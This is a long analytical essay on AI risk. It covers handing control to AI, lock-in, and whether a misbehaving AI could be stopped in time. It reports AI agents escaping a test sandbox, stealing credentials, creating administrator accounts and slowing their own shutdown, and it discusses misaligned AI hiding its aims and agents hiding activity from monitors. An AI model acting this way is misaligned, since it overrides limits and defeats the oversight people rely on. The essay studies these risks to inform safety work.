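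Asked why a few months wouldn't be enough, Kokotajlo replied that a misaligned AI might hide its aims until it no longer needed to, so developers can't rely on noticing each fault and fixing it. They would probably have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence and might have to redo some training runs. He also doubts that human researchers could solve alignment in a decade on their own, so he is counting on aligned, expert-level AIs to do much of the research. Plan A and an early handoff both require people to trust AIs with alignment work, but Plan A would give people years to find out whether that trust was justified, and outsiders could examine the research.

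Plan A's weak point is politics. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the scenario, calls a joint regulatory regime with China the plan's linchpin. In the scenario, analysts keep warning that China would continue its research if America slowed down alone. The Plan A team puts the chance of something like the plan happening at 5 to 20%, and Kokotajlo thinks that even then there would be about a 15% chance of total catastrophe. He told Lawfare he partly regrets having almost nothing important happen in the story before the deal with China. He now thinks serious American regulation would make a deal more likely.

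The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, has a stricter proposal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) calls for a coalition led by the United States and China to limit the size of training runs and restrict dangerous research until AI development can proceed without catastrophic risk. People could keep using today's safe AI in the meantime.

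### Release the models, keep them or stop?

On 24 November 2026, Mills reported in Axios that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Staff were debating whether to release future frontier models, keep them for internal use, or stop training new ones. Mills had spoken to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates.

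Releasing a model lets outsiders study it, but it also gives dangerous abilities to anyone who can get past the safeguards. Keeping it inside the company avoids that problem but creates another, because the company can still use the model to build its successor. Anthropic was already doing some of this by August. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an unreleased model that the company used heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

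Of the three options, only stopping training would prevent that company from having a more capable model. Existing models would still be in use, and competitors could carry on. Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, reports that in September the chief executives of both companies, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, supported coordinating the pace of development so that careful companies wouldn't have to slow down alone.

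Neither company publicly committed to one of the options. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so put it at a disadvantage. Mills's sources are anonymous, so outsiders can't judge how representative they are. Some of the sources thought the problems could be fixed. The power of the unreleased models is easier to confirm, since one of them proved the Riemann hypothesis.

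### The dispute over AI decision-making

The day after that report, Axios published another, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026). Mills reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. She also collected past remarks by Amodei. He had said that people would really want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, and that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their enemies used them first, but that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

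Supporters of putting an AI in charge often compare it to self-driving cars. Once cars drive more safely than people, they argue, insisting on human drivers causes avoidable deaths. The argument is a good one for driving, because cars make millions of similar journeys and we can count the crashes. But nobody has a comparable record for running a country. There are few countries, their circumstances differ, and people disagree about what would count as governing one well.

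Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, without naming Anthropic, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman, who also did not name Anthropic, said he wanted people to have agency over the future, and at a conference that month he called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to Castro (2026) in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He distinguished letting AI govern society, which he opposes, from letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also saw reasons to slow or stop some automation, including using AI to build more powerful AI without enough human supervision. Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*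 (2026) notes that he did not address his earlier remarks.

His distinction is useful, but many important jobs fit both categories. Setting interest rates has a clear aim, but it also affects who can afford a house. Training the next AI model is a technical job, but it could determine what a future decision-maker values. If AIs took over enough of these jobs, they would be making the important decisions even though no one had asked them to govern.

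Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reports that Amodei also accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". In his view, they repeated slogans about human control without changing their products. Five days later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a more specific proposal in *People must remain in control of the future*, calling for AI companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. A company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

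OpenAI suggests measuring progress by *perplexity*, which expresses how well a model predicts text. If a model assigns probabilities p₁ to p_N to the N fragments that actually come next, its perplexity is

exp( −(1/N) · (ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) ).

A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between eight equally likely text fragments. Better models score lower. Perplexity is hard to dispute once everyone agrees on the text, which makes it attractive for an agreement between competitors. But it doesn't measure what a model is trying to do or what its developer allows it to do, and two models with the same score could differ greatly in both.

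Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's post does not specify the first limit, who would check that companies obeyed, or what would happen if one didn't. Still, Amodei's accusation is not entirely fair to OpenAI, which temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models in September after an agent got out of its sandbox. OpenAI says the pause hurt its competitive position.

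### What makes a choice considered

Nobody in this dispute publicly defends hastily handing control to an AI, but haste is hard to recognise when the people involved believe they are being careful. Four requirements help: evidence, alternatives, legitimate authority and a way to reverse the handover.

The evidence for putting an AI in charge has to be about that particular AI, acting with as much authority as it would be given. A year of good advice from an AI is weak evidence about how it will behave once nobody can overrule it. Some of the evidence should also come from people who gain nothing from the handover and have enough access to find out if the AI isn't ready.

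Alternatives to handing control to an AI are easy to dismiss when time is short. Greenblatt and Stastny say a developer should hand over only if its best guess is that this beats the other options, and they warn that as time runs out, even an extremely risky handoff may pass that test. A company that spent a year ignoring chances to slow down could therefore reason correctly on the last day and still have chosen badly. The test should also cover how the other options disappeared.

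*Legitimate authority* depends on who would bear the consequences. A company's board can decide to let an AI run its warehouses, but it has no right to decide for everyone who will control the future, however good its evidence. A national legislature has a better claim, but it doesn't represent people in other countries, and no existing institution clearly represents everyone. An agreement between many governments, openly debated in each, is probably the closest we could get to legitimate authority.

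*A way back* means that people can still withdraw the AI's authority and do its work without it. Some good decisions are irreversible, so a choice without a way back can still be well considered, but it should have stronger evidence and wider agreement behind it. A city council could reasonably let an AI run the traffic lights for a year based on a modest trial, if it kept the old controllers connected. A president who secretly gave an AI command of the country's missiles, because a rival was rumoured to have done the same, would fail all four requirements.

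## How a limited period of operation could have lasting effects

Engineers could repair everything done by the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so the incident doesn't support the second premise, that an AI operating for a limited time can have lasting effects. The evidence for that premise so far consists mostly of arguments about future AI, with some history and a few mathematical models.

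The premise requires effects that are both important and lasting. The losses in the flash crash of 2010, for example, were large but did not last. Other effects last but are unimportant. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Christian Tarsney points out that if he buried a corrosion-resistant object deep underground, he could be reasonably confident that it would still be there in a million years.

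*Lock-in* is a state in which some feature of society, such as its rulers or values, becomes very hard to change for a very long time. This description is ambiguous because a change can be easy for one person and impossible for everyone else, as when a dictator could free his country tomorrow but never will. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman avoid this problem in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) by defining lock-in through prediction. A feature becomes locked in at a certain moment if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before that moment and is much less uncertain afterwards, as judged by a hypothetical observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours. This definition covers both human extinction and a thoughtful society's settled opinion. They admit that it has the drawback of treating such an opinion the same as a rash decision to freeze somebody's current beliefs.

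In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill prefers the term "path-dependence". He looks for effects that could easily not have happened, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that predictably make the future better or worse. The second premise does not depend on meeting this very high standard, since it is enough for an important effect to last for generations after the AI is turned off.

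### The arithmetic of persistence

Suppose that an effect has the same small chance h of being reversed in every year. The chance that it lasts T years is then approximately

exp(−hT)

and its mean duration is 1/h years. Three values of h give very different futures:

| Yearly chance of reversal | Mean duration | Chance of lasting 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 years | 37% | 0.005% | practically zero |
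| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.0001% | 1 million years | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% |

Even a law that parliament has only a one-in-a-hundred chance of repealing each year will probably be gone within a century. For an even chance of lasting a thousand years, the yearly chance of reversal has to be below about 0.07%, or one in 1,440.

Tarsney uses the same formula to study how far people today can influence the distant future, but defines what ends an effect more broadly. He counts "exogenous nullifying events", after which the world is the same whether or not the original act took place. Such an event can undo the act's result or produce the same result in a world where the act never happened.

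Suppose an AI that runs a ministry for a year sets up a national register of everyone's movements. The AI's effect ends if a later government destroys the register. It also ends when some government would have built one anyway, because from then on the AI has made no difference. If the yearly chances of these two events are 1% and 2%, the effect has about a 3% chance of ending each year and lasts about 33 years on average, though the register itself could last much longer.

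Tarsney suspects that changes to institutions and values are relatively easy to undo, or to achieve later if the first attempt fails. If so, h would be higher for these changes than for human extinction. This is a problem for the second premise, because most of the ways an AI might shape the future involve changing institutions or values.

The value of h probably won't stay constant over the next few centuries. Tarsney uses a constant h partly for simplicity, and his model only starts a thousand years from now, when he assumes that nobody can foresee particular events. We know more about the nearer future. For example, a dictatorship is in more danger in the month its leader dies, and a regime that survives its first few years may become harder to remove.

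If h changes over time, the sum of the yearly chances replaces hT in the formula. Suppose a regime starts with a 1% yearly chance of falling and halves that chance every 50 years by improving its defences. The yearly chances never add up to more than about 0.7, so the regime has just under a 50% chance of lasting forever. With a constant 1% chance, it would almost certainly fall within a thousand years.

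Uncertainty about h, the yearly chance that an effect ends, also changes how likely the effect is to last. If h is equally likely to be 1% or 0.0001%, its average is about 0.5%, and using that average gives a 0.7% chance of lasting a thousand years. The correct answer is about 50%, because the effect would almost certainly last at the lower rate and almost certainly end at the higher one. Sceptics who think lasting effects are merely unlikely therefore can't dismiss them by using an average rate.

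The yearly chance of disruption could also rise. As Tarsney notes, people a hundred years ago could not have imagined most of the threats to civilisation that worry us most today, so future inventions may disrupt arrangements that look secure now.

### Goals that outlive their founders

Founders of states and religions have often wanted their aims to last forever, but founders die, their followers disagree about what they meant, and later generations want something else. Finnveden and his co-authors argue that AGI could remove each of these obstacles, so that an institution could pursue almost any goal for millions of years.

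The institution would begin by recording its goal in more detail than writing allows. Its founders could spend a long time discussing their aims with an AI, including many awkward cases, and the institution could then store that AI and consult it about new cases. By contrast, nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a technology they never saw.

Digital storage can preserve such a record almost perfectly. A computer can keep several copies of each digit and use the majority value. If each copy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, the majority of three is wrong about three times in a million, and adding copies reduces the error exponentially. This works only when the errors are independent. A fire would destroy every copy in the same building, so the institution would spread its copies around the world. Only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate effort could then destroy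 them all.

A stored goal has no effect unless someone enforces it. Human institutions rely on soldiers, police officers and clerks, who may stop believing in the cause. AGI systems could do all of these jobs, and they wouldn't age or need successors.

Finnveden and colleagues cite conflicting evidence on how much the ageing of rulers matters. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks that the succession of leaders was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would rule only four years longer if ageing were eliminated. If Sandberg is right, replacing the people who could rebel matters much more than having rulers who never die.

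The AIs would have to keep learning about the world, and what they learned could change their goals. To guard against this, the institution could start up the original AI, without any later experience, whenever it faced a hard case. It could also give many copies different summaries of the case and compare their answers. If some argument kept changing the AIs' minds, the institution could prevent them from hearing it. At the extreme, it could stop philosophy and technology from advancing at all.

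Finally, the institution would have to survive opposition and natural disasters. If it already had uncontested military and economic power, it could build more loyal AIs than there are people, enough to watch everyone if necessary. It would need to stop others from making weapons of mass destruction, building up a rival power or leaving to settle in space. Natural disasters would be less of a threat, since AIs don't need crops and could run on nuclear power if dust blocked out the sun.

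Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about storage and defence solid. They are less sure that people can align AIs and keep them aligned, though an institution with no competitors would be free to use slow and expensive methods. They are most confident about a civilisation that stays on Earth for millions of years, because it could stagnate.

This argument is about what is feasible, and the paper has much less on what is likely. An AI that runs by mistake for a week does not have uncontested military power, and nobody has solved alignment for it. The AIs in the argument also never stop running, whereas the second premise is about what remains after an AI has stopped. The argument therefore supports the premise only if a short period of operation can lead to an institution of this kind.

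A limited period of operation could have lasting effects through what MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". A government that is secure for ten years can use that time to make itself secure for another twenty, then forty, and so on. If each stage had a 90% chance of success, the government would have about a 35% chance of getting through ten stages, which would cover 10,230 years. On this account, an AI could affect the next ten thousand years by helping decide who is in power at the start, perhaps within a few weeks. The 90% figure is the weak point, because the government would face new rivals and new technologies at each stage, and nobody has evidence of how often it would succeed.

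### What a short run could leave behind

The simplest lasting effect is irreversible harm, because it persists without anything maintaining it. If an AI helps someone release a deadly pathogen, switching the AI off afterwards doesn't bring back the people who died. Even enormous harm doesn't necessarily settle the long-run future, since survivors can rebuild. Extinction is the clear exception, although MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that, if most other mammals survived us, another species would eventually build a civilisation during the hundreds of millions of years that Earth will remain habitable. Tarsney considers it safe to assume that the yearly chance of a replacement civilisation, from Earth or elsewhere, is no more than one in a million.

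An AI can also pass traits on to later AIs, since developers already use their models to help build new ones. Suppose an agent that prepares training examples has a fault that makes it favour overconfident answers. Engineers retire it, but the next model has already learned the same tendency from those examples, and it prepares the examples for the model after that.

How long the habit lasts depends on how reliably each model passes it on. If the company trains a new model every six months and each one has a 90% chance of inheriting the habit from the last, the habit has a 12% chance of surviving for ten years. If the chance of inheriting it is 99%, the chance of it surviving that long is 82%. An agent that wanted its successors to share its aims could try to make inheritance more likely by hiding what it was doing. Developers can stop the habit from being passed on by training a model on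 material that the faulty one never influenced, though this becomes harder as AIs produce more of the code and data.

Even people who choose their AIs' values carefully could cause lock-in. MacAskill expects most future minds to be AIs whose preferences are chosen by their designers. Human children don't inherit their parents' values exactly, which gives each generation a chance to drop old mistakes. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science usually progresses in a similar way, because older scientists die and newer ones hold better views. If designers gave every new AI the moral views of the 2020s, society could lose one of the ways it improves those views.

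Concentrated power can outlast the AI that produced it. Suppose an AI helps a small group seize a country in a month, and the group then switches it off. The group would still have the army and the treasury, but it would also face the ordinary problems of a dictatorship, such as disloyal officers and foreign enemies. Hitler's regime, which he said would last a thousand years, lasted twelve. To last much longer, the group would probably have to keep using AI. For example, MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s training AIs to imitate him and putting one in every post in the Politburo, the police and the army.

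AIs could also enforce treaties. MacAskill describes a treaty between two countries whose military and police AIs are all built to obey it. Each side would need to inspect the other's AIs, which current methods don't allow. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) add that a country could use AI to make an irrevocable commitment unilaterally, for instance to retaliate if attacked with weapons of mass destruction. Two frightened governments could make such commitments in an afternoon and be unable to withdraw them after the crisis. Some AI-enforced treaties would be worth having, since they could prevent wars. An expiry date would keep much of that benefit with less risk of lock-in.

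An AI can also survive being switched off by spreading copies of itself. Suppose 1,000 copies of a model are running on other people's computers, and the owners find and delete half of them each year. If nobody makes any more, about one will be left after ten years. If the copies, or people who find them useful, make new ones faster than owners delete them, the number grows. But a surviving copy may have very little influence, because someone has to pay for its computing power, and after a few years it will be competing with much better models. Copies are most dangerous when they can do lasting harm soon after they spread, or when they can improve themselves.

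### Assistants that hold their users back

An AI could also slow down changes in people's values without trying to. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, study this in a mathematical model of people who each have a personal AI assistant. V stands for a user's values, M for the assistant's estimate of them, and E for the values that would suit present conditions best. Leaving out random exploration and the influence of friends, the model becomes:

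M(t+1) = M(t) + λ(V(t) − M(t))

V(t+1) = V(t) + α(M(t) − V(t)) + w(E(t) − V(t))

Here λ sets how quickly the assistant updates its estimate, α how strongly it influences the user, and w how quickly the user learns from experience. Because M is an average of the user's past values, the assistant pulls users back towards what they used to believe.

If conditions change steadily, so that E moves by v at each step, people's values eventually follow at a fixed distance of

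(v/w)(1 + α/λ).

Without assistants, the distance is v/w. With them, it doubles if α equals λ and is ten times as large if α is nine times λ. An assistant can have this effect without having an agenda. In the model, users trust an assistant that agrees with them, even when both are wrong about the world, so they get no signal of the error. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap" and suggest that assistants should adapt more as conditions change.

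The same equations count against the second premise, though. If people stop using assistants, α falls to zero and the distance shrinks back to v/w, so this kind of lock-in lasts only as long as people keep using the AI. The model also assumes that some set of values is best for the conditions and that people gradually learn it, which is an optimistic view of how societies change.

Experiments with real people show some persistence, though over much shorter periods. Tomašev and colleagues cite Costello and colleagues (2024), who found that brief conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average for at least two months. That is a long time for a short conversation to have an effect, but it is little evidence about whether effects could last for generations.

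*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes a loop that could outlast any one model. Models learn people's beliefs from text and repeat them to users, whose writing then helps to train later models. An AI that ran for only a year would have changed some of the text that later models learn from. The paper predicts that the loop will eventually lead a population to agree on false beliefs. This is still a hypothesis, and the outcome depends partly on how much people, or AIs built for the purpose, keep exploring other ideas.

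### Why most effects fade

There are many historical reasons to doubt that a limited period of AI operation would have lasting effects. Japan's rulers almost completely suppressed guns while the country was isolated, and a social order led by samurai lasted more than 200 years. When an American fleet arrived in 1853, Japan took up firearms again to defend itself. The policy had lasted because no foreign rival was challenging it. An arrangement that an AI imposed on one country would come under similar pressure as soon as other countries did better without it.

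MacAskill replies that past upheaval doesn't guarantee future upheaval. A roulette ball moves unpredictably, but it always comes to rest. He thinks the main causes of change could also disappear. A world government would have no foreign rivals, and a society that had already made every important discovery would face no new technologies. Even without a world government, countries could keep what they had if defence became much easier than attack.

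This is a good reply to the claim that history proves that nothing can last, but it gives less support to the claim that a brief AI deployment would have lasting effects, because none of those conditions holds today. The AI would have to bring one of them about or act shortly before one arose. MacAskill thinks one could arise soon, because AGI might compress a great deal of technological progress into years or decades. He estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the future could be, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover. The estimate is a personal judgement, and he says he is not confident that the events it depends on will happen.

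Some effects have outlasted their causes without any advanced technology. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) draws on research that traces differences in people's values to institutions that vanished long ago. Values and institutions support each other, so a change in one can survive after its cause has gone. MacAskill's example is the US Constitution, which has helped to preserve some of its framers' values for more than two centuries. These cases show that h can be low for a few features of society, but not that it usually is, because we mostly study the influences that survived. The framers also intended the Constitution to last, and many people since have worked to keep it.

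Holden Karnofsky takes lock-in seriously, but in *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021) he named it as a weak point of his own argument that this century could be the most important in history, and called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". He had linked to informal notes by Riedel, who later co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*. That paper made the reasoning much more detailed, but nobody can yet check it against a working institution.

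### Does the AI need a long-term goal?

An AI that starts by accident may have no stable aim to preserve. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were only after a passing score. An agent like that has no reason to found an institution or plan for its successors. If it did acquire a larger aim, the aim might change as the agent learned more. This objection is strong against some of the mechanisms and hardly affects others:

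| Mechanism | Does the AI need a long-term goal? | Who or what else could make the effect last? |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible harm | No, one mistake could be enough | Nothing has to |
| Shaping later AIs | No, but a goal would make it more likely to last | Developers who don't notice the fault, or who like the result |
| Concentrating power | No, it can simply follow orders | The people who gain power |
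| AI-enforced institutions | Yes, it must keep enforcing the same rules | Founders can choose the goal, but AIs have to keep to it |
| Spreading copies | No, if copying helps with a task or people do it | Users who want their own copy |
| Slowing changes in values | No, it only has to match its users | Habit, and text that trains later models |

An accidental deployment could most plausibly have a lasting effect by causing irreversible harm or faults in later AIs. Either could result from a task that has nothing to do with the long-run future. Most accidents would cause neither, because the AI would need access to something dangerous or a role in training its successor.

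An AI that gains authority by drift, over several years, has more chances to influence later models, and people may come to depend on it so heavily that they keep it running themselves. People could also lose influence gradually ("gradual disempowerment") even if no AI is aiming for that result.

An AI with no goal of its own can still have lasting effects if the people who deploy it carelessly give it one. A government might order its AIs to protect the present constitution against all future changes, in which case perfectly obedient AIs would be the most dangerous kind. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest that an institution could resist all change except from a few sources its founders endorse, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. A government acting in a hurry might omit these exceptions or define them too narrowly for later voters to use.

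## Whether the AI could be stopped in time

The third premise is that people may not stop an AI more powerful than today's systems before the point of no return. A common reply is that they could switch it off. This is true of most current systems. If a chatbot starts giving dangerous medical advice, its owner can shut down the servers.

The point of no return, after which stopping the AI no longer undoes its main effects, can pass without anyone noticing. If an AI helps someone make a contagious virus, that point might be the day the first infected passengers land in a dozen cities, a week or more before hospitals see anything unusual. In *The date of AI Takeover*, Kokotajlo defines the point of no return for AI takeover as the day when people working to reduce the risk can no longer reduce it significantly. He thinks that day could come years before anyone deploys a superhuman AGI.

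How long an AI can still be stopped depends on what people are able to do. If a company can delete only the copies of a model on its own servers, it may be too late once a single copy gets out. If the operators of every large data centre could recognise the model and refuse to run it, the company would have longer to act.

### The stopping condition

Stopping an AI fails when the time to a lasting effect is shorter than the time people need to respond:

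E < D + C + S

E is the time from the start of the harmful activity to the point of no return. People take time D to detect the problem, C to decide to act, and S to carry out the shutdown.

The attack on Hugging Face supplies real values for all four, if we pretend that the first theft of the company's internal credentials was irreversible. What follows is an illustration, not a forecast. The times come from OpenAI's timeline and start when its agents regained internet access in July:

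| | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | Internet access, 8 July, 00:06 | First theft of credentials, 11 July, 04:38 | 76.5 hours |
| D | Internet access, 8 July, 00:06 | OpenAI's alert, 19 July, 12:03 | 276 hours |
| C | OpenAI's alert, 19 July, 12:03 | Staff begin stopping the runs, 17:37 | 5.6 hours |
| S | Staff begin stopping the runs, 17:37 | OpenAI has blocked new runs, 20 July | About 24 hours |

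The response took about 306 hours, four times as long as the agents needed. Deciding and shutting down took about 30 hours in July, so at that pace OpenAI would have had to notice the problem within 47 hours. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the theft, but that might still have left less than the 30 hours required. OpenAI has since told staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

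If we count the alert of 27 June in the same incident, OpenAI detected the problem two weeks before the theft, but staff judged the alert not serious enough to stop the test. OpenAI took the compromised server offline on 5 July, but resumed testing two days later and didn't begin shutting down ExploitGym until 19 July. A faster alarm would not have helped much if the people who received it had made the same judgement.

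Now suppose that OpenAI can shut everything down in one hour. The next table shows how long it would have to notice the problem if the agents worked faster or the decision took longer:

| Speed of the agents | Decision takes 30 minutes | 5.6 hours | 3 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in July | 75 hours | 70 hours | 3.5 hours |
| 10 times as fast | 6 hours | 1 hour | Too late |
| 100 times as fast | Too late | Too late | Too late |

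Three days would be quick for a government. In the last row the agents need only 46 minutes, so only an automatic halt could work. Knight Capital took about that long to stop its faulty trading software while its staff were watching.

A model that runs ten times as fast doesn't complete every task ten times as fast, because it still has to wait for other computers and people. Defenders can also use AI. Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, and finished in hours what would usually take days.

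The AI can also slow the response by hiding its activity, which increases D, or by gaining control of the defenders' systems, which increases S. On 19 July, while OpenAI was still working out what its alert meant, the agents took control of one of the underlying machines and created an administrator account for themselves. Staff deleted that account eight hours later.

### What a shutdown involves

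There is no single off switch for AI, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). A company can turn off individual servers, but a powerful AI runs on many computers at once.

Besides ending the agents' runs, OpenAI staff had to remove 22 administrator accounts the agents had created, disable 311 storage areas they had used for messages, and rebuild the computer cluster the agents had broken into. Some of the agents' files were on another company's service. Leaving any of this in place would have been risky, because agents running a different model had already used leftover keys to get back in.

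A developer saves many versions of a model during training and builds new models from them, and these may share its faults. OpenAI stopped the main model and those it had derived from it, but it overlooked one version, which kept running for six days after staff had reported that all of them were shut down.

This was still an easy case, because only a few people at OpenAI used the main model and no customer depended on it. The attack also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, and the company kept its products available throughout. The decision would be harder if the suspect model answered emergency calls in 30 cities. Switching it off would certainly delay some ambulances, while leaving it on might do no harm. The manager on duty would want to be very sure before acting, and even more so as more cities signed up.

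If one company shuts down its model, a rival's model keeps running, even if it has the same fault, and nobody can recall a model whose weights are public. A government could order every data centre in the country to cut the power, but this would also disable the AI that defenders were using.

### Able, allowed and willing

Someone must also have the authority to order a shutdown and be willing to use it. OpenAI's staff showed on 19 July that they could stop the test. They could presumably have done the same on 27 June, but thought it unnecessary.

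Authority also seems to have been unclear at OpenAI, whose plans after the incident include deciding who can pause an activity, isolate a system or approve a restart. The company is also working on a system that would end a test automatically if the staff it alerted didn't respond. This would help if all of them were asleep, but not if someone saw the alert and thought it was harmless.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of the US Congress introduced in July 2026, would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it. But the Secretary would first need to know that something was wrong. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that developers would have to report only a short list of events, such as ten or more deaths or $100 million in damage, and only if they happened outside structured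 testing. The attack on Hugging Face began in a test, so OpenAI might not have had to report it.

Governments may also hesitate because they don't know who is attacking. In an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants played the US National Security Council during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents and found that they needed to attribute the attack properly to shape an international response. In the real case, Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. But OpenAI confirmed that its models were responsible only about ten days after the break-in. Ten days of uncertainty would be much more dangerous if the target were an air force whose commanders suspected another country.

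Officials can practise responding to an AI emergency. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France in which 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members in a simulated crisis. Such exercises probably help officials make decisions faster once they recognise an emergency. They are less useful for learning to recognise one, because participants already know that something is about to go wrong.

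*AI timelines and points of no return* discusses a "soft" point of no return, at which people could in theory still turn AI systems off but governments no longer have the political will. One reader objected that this isn't really a point of no return, because political will comes and goes. The objection is fair unless the AI's effects become permanent before that will returns.

### Degrees of loss of control

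*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), another report from Apollo Research, distinguishes three degrees of failure to stop an AI in time. A *deviation* does some harm but is easy to contain. *Bounded loss of control* does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. *Strict loss of control* is permanent and affects all of humanity, as extinction would. The line between a deviation and bounded loss of control is about $1.4 billion in damage, a figure adapted from a US government threshold for a national-level cyberattack.

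A review of 130 works found 40 scenarios of lost control, but only 12 were concrete enough to estimate their economic cost. Of those 12, eight were classed as bounded loss of control and four as strict. The attack on Hugging Face was almost certainly a deviation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) rates it as Level 2 on a scale from 0 to 5, along with incidents involving Anthropic's models. This scale measures warning signs, such as whether an AI has taken resources without permission on real systems, so an incident can rank fairly high without doing much damage. The scale is therefore more useful than a measure of damage for deciding when to worry.

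The *Playbook* defines a second quantity, persistence, as how hard it is to prevent the AI from doing anything more and how hard it is to interrupt the harm it has already started. Switching the AI off solves only the first problem. Stix and colleagues compare the second to stopping a row of dominoes halfway through its fall.

They use the same estimate of economic cost for both severity and persistence, though, so their chart can't show an effect that has a low economic cost but is permanent. They also leave out human disempowerment because it is too uncertain. If a country gradually let AIs make all its important decisions, its economy might grow the whole time. The three degrees therefore suit sudden catastrophes better than lock-in.

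Stix and colleagues expect competition to lead society into a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI has, or could get, enough ability and access to cause a loss of control. Misalignment or an ordinary malfunction could then trigger one. They argue that because nobody can guarantee that a system will never malfunction, people should assume that a loss of control will eventually happen unless they keep preventing it. They call this state of continued prevention "perennial suspension".

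"Eventually" could mean a very long time. If the chance of a trigger getting past the safeguards were one in a thousand each year, the average wait would be a thousand years, and better safeguards could make it longer. The *Playbook* gives no probabilities, so its argument is of little help in estimating how soon a trigger will get through. It is still a good reason to keep safeguards in place after years without trouble.

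Its advice on preparation fits the stopping condition well. Giving an AI only the tools and permissions it needs makes E longer, because the AI has to get past more obstacles before it can do lasting harm. Monitoring makes D shorter. An emergency plan agreed on in advance makes C and S shorter, because nobody has to work out during the emergency who is allowed to cut off a customer.

Some preparation has to come well before an emergency. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates cases where regaining control would be "extremely costly" from those where it would be "impossible". For the impossible cases, it recommends investing now in resilience by limiting what an AI could attack. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) also calls for strong safety cultures among governments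 and developers. Safety culture affects how quickly people decide, too, because an employee who expects to be punished for a false alarm will wait for more evidence.

### Could people take the decisions back?

Even a decision handoff, after which AIs make the important decisions in practice, might be temporary. AIs that shared human values would have reasons to return those decisions to people once the emergency was over. They might be unsure what people want on larger questions, such as whether to settle space, and prefer to let people decide. They might also be better than people at negotiating a slowdown between rivals, which would give human institutions time to catch up. Human decision-makers have a security advantage over AIs, because someone who steals a model's weights can run the model thousands of times to find out how to manipulate it, and nobody can do that with a human leader.

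If AIs might hand decisions back to humans, it would be foolish to abolish the parliaments and ministries that would receive them. But keeping the institutions may not be enough, because the people in them may no longer know how to do the work. Officials who review an AI's proposals get practice at judging solutions, but not at coming up with options, choosing between them under pressure and carrying out the choice. Their ability to judge also depends on having done similar work themselves.

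Suppose a finance ministry lets an AI write the national budget from 2030. At first, all the senior officials have written budgets themselves. If a tenth of them leave each year, half are gone in less than seven years, and their successors have only ever commented on the AI's drafts. Those comments may sound sensible for years after the ministry has lost the ability to write a budget without the AI, and nothing will reveal the loss if the AI does the job well.

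Regular practice without the AI could partly preserve people's ability to take over from it. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, because constant use of automatic systems could weaken their ability to recover from trouble. A ministry could likewise write every fifth budget itself. That budget would probably be worse than the AI's, and the minister would have to explain to voters that staff needed the practice.

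People have rebuilt governments from very bad positions. West Germany did so after 1945, but largely with officials who had done the work before. After a generation of government by AI, few such people might be left, and the country might have become too complicated for the old methods.

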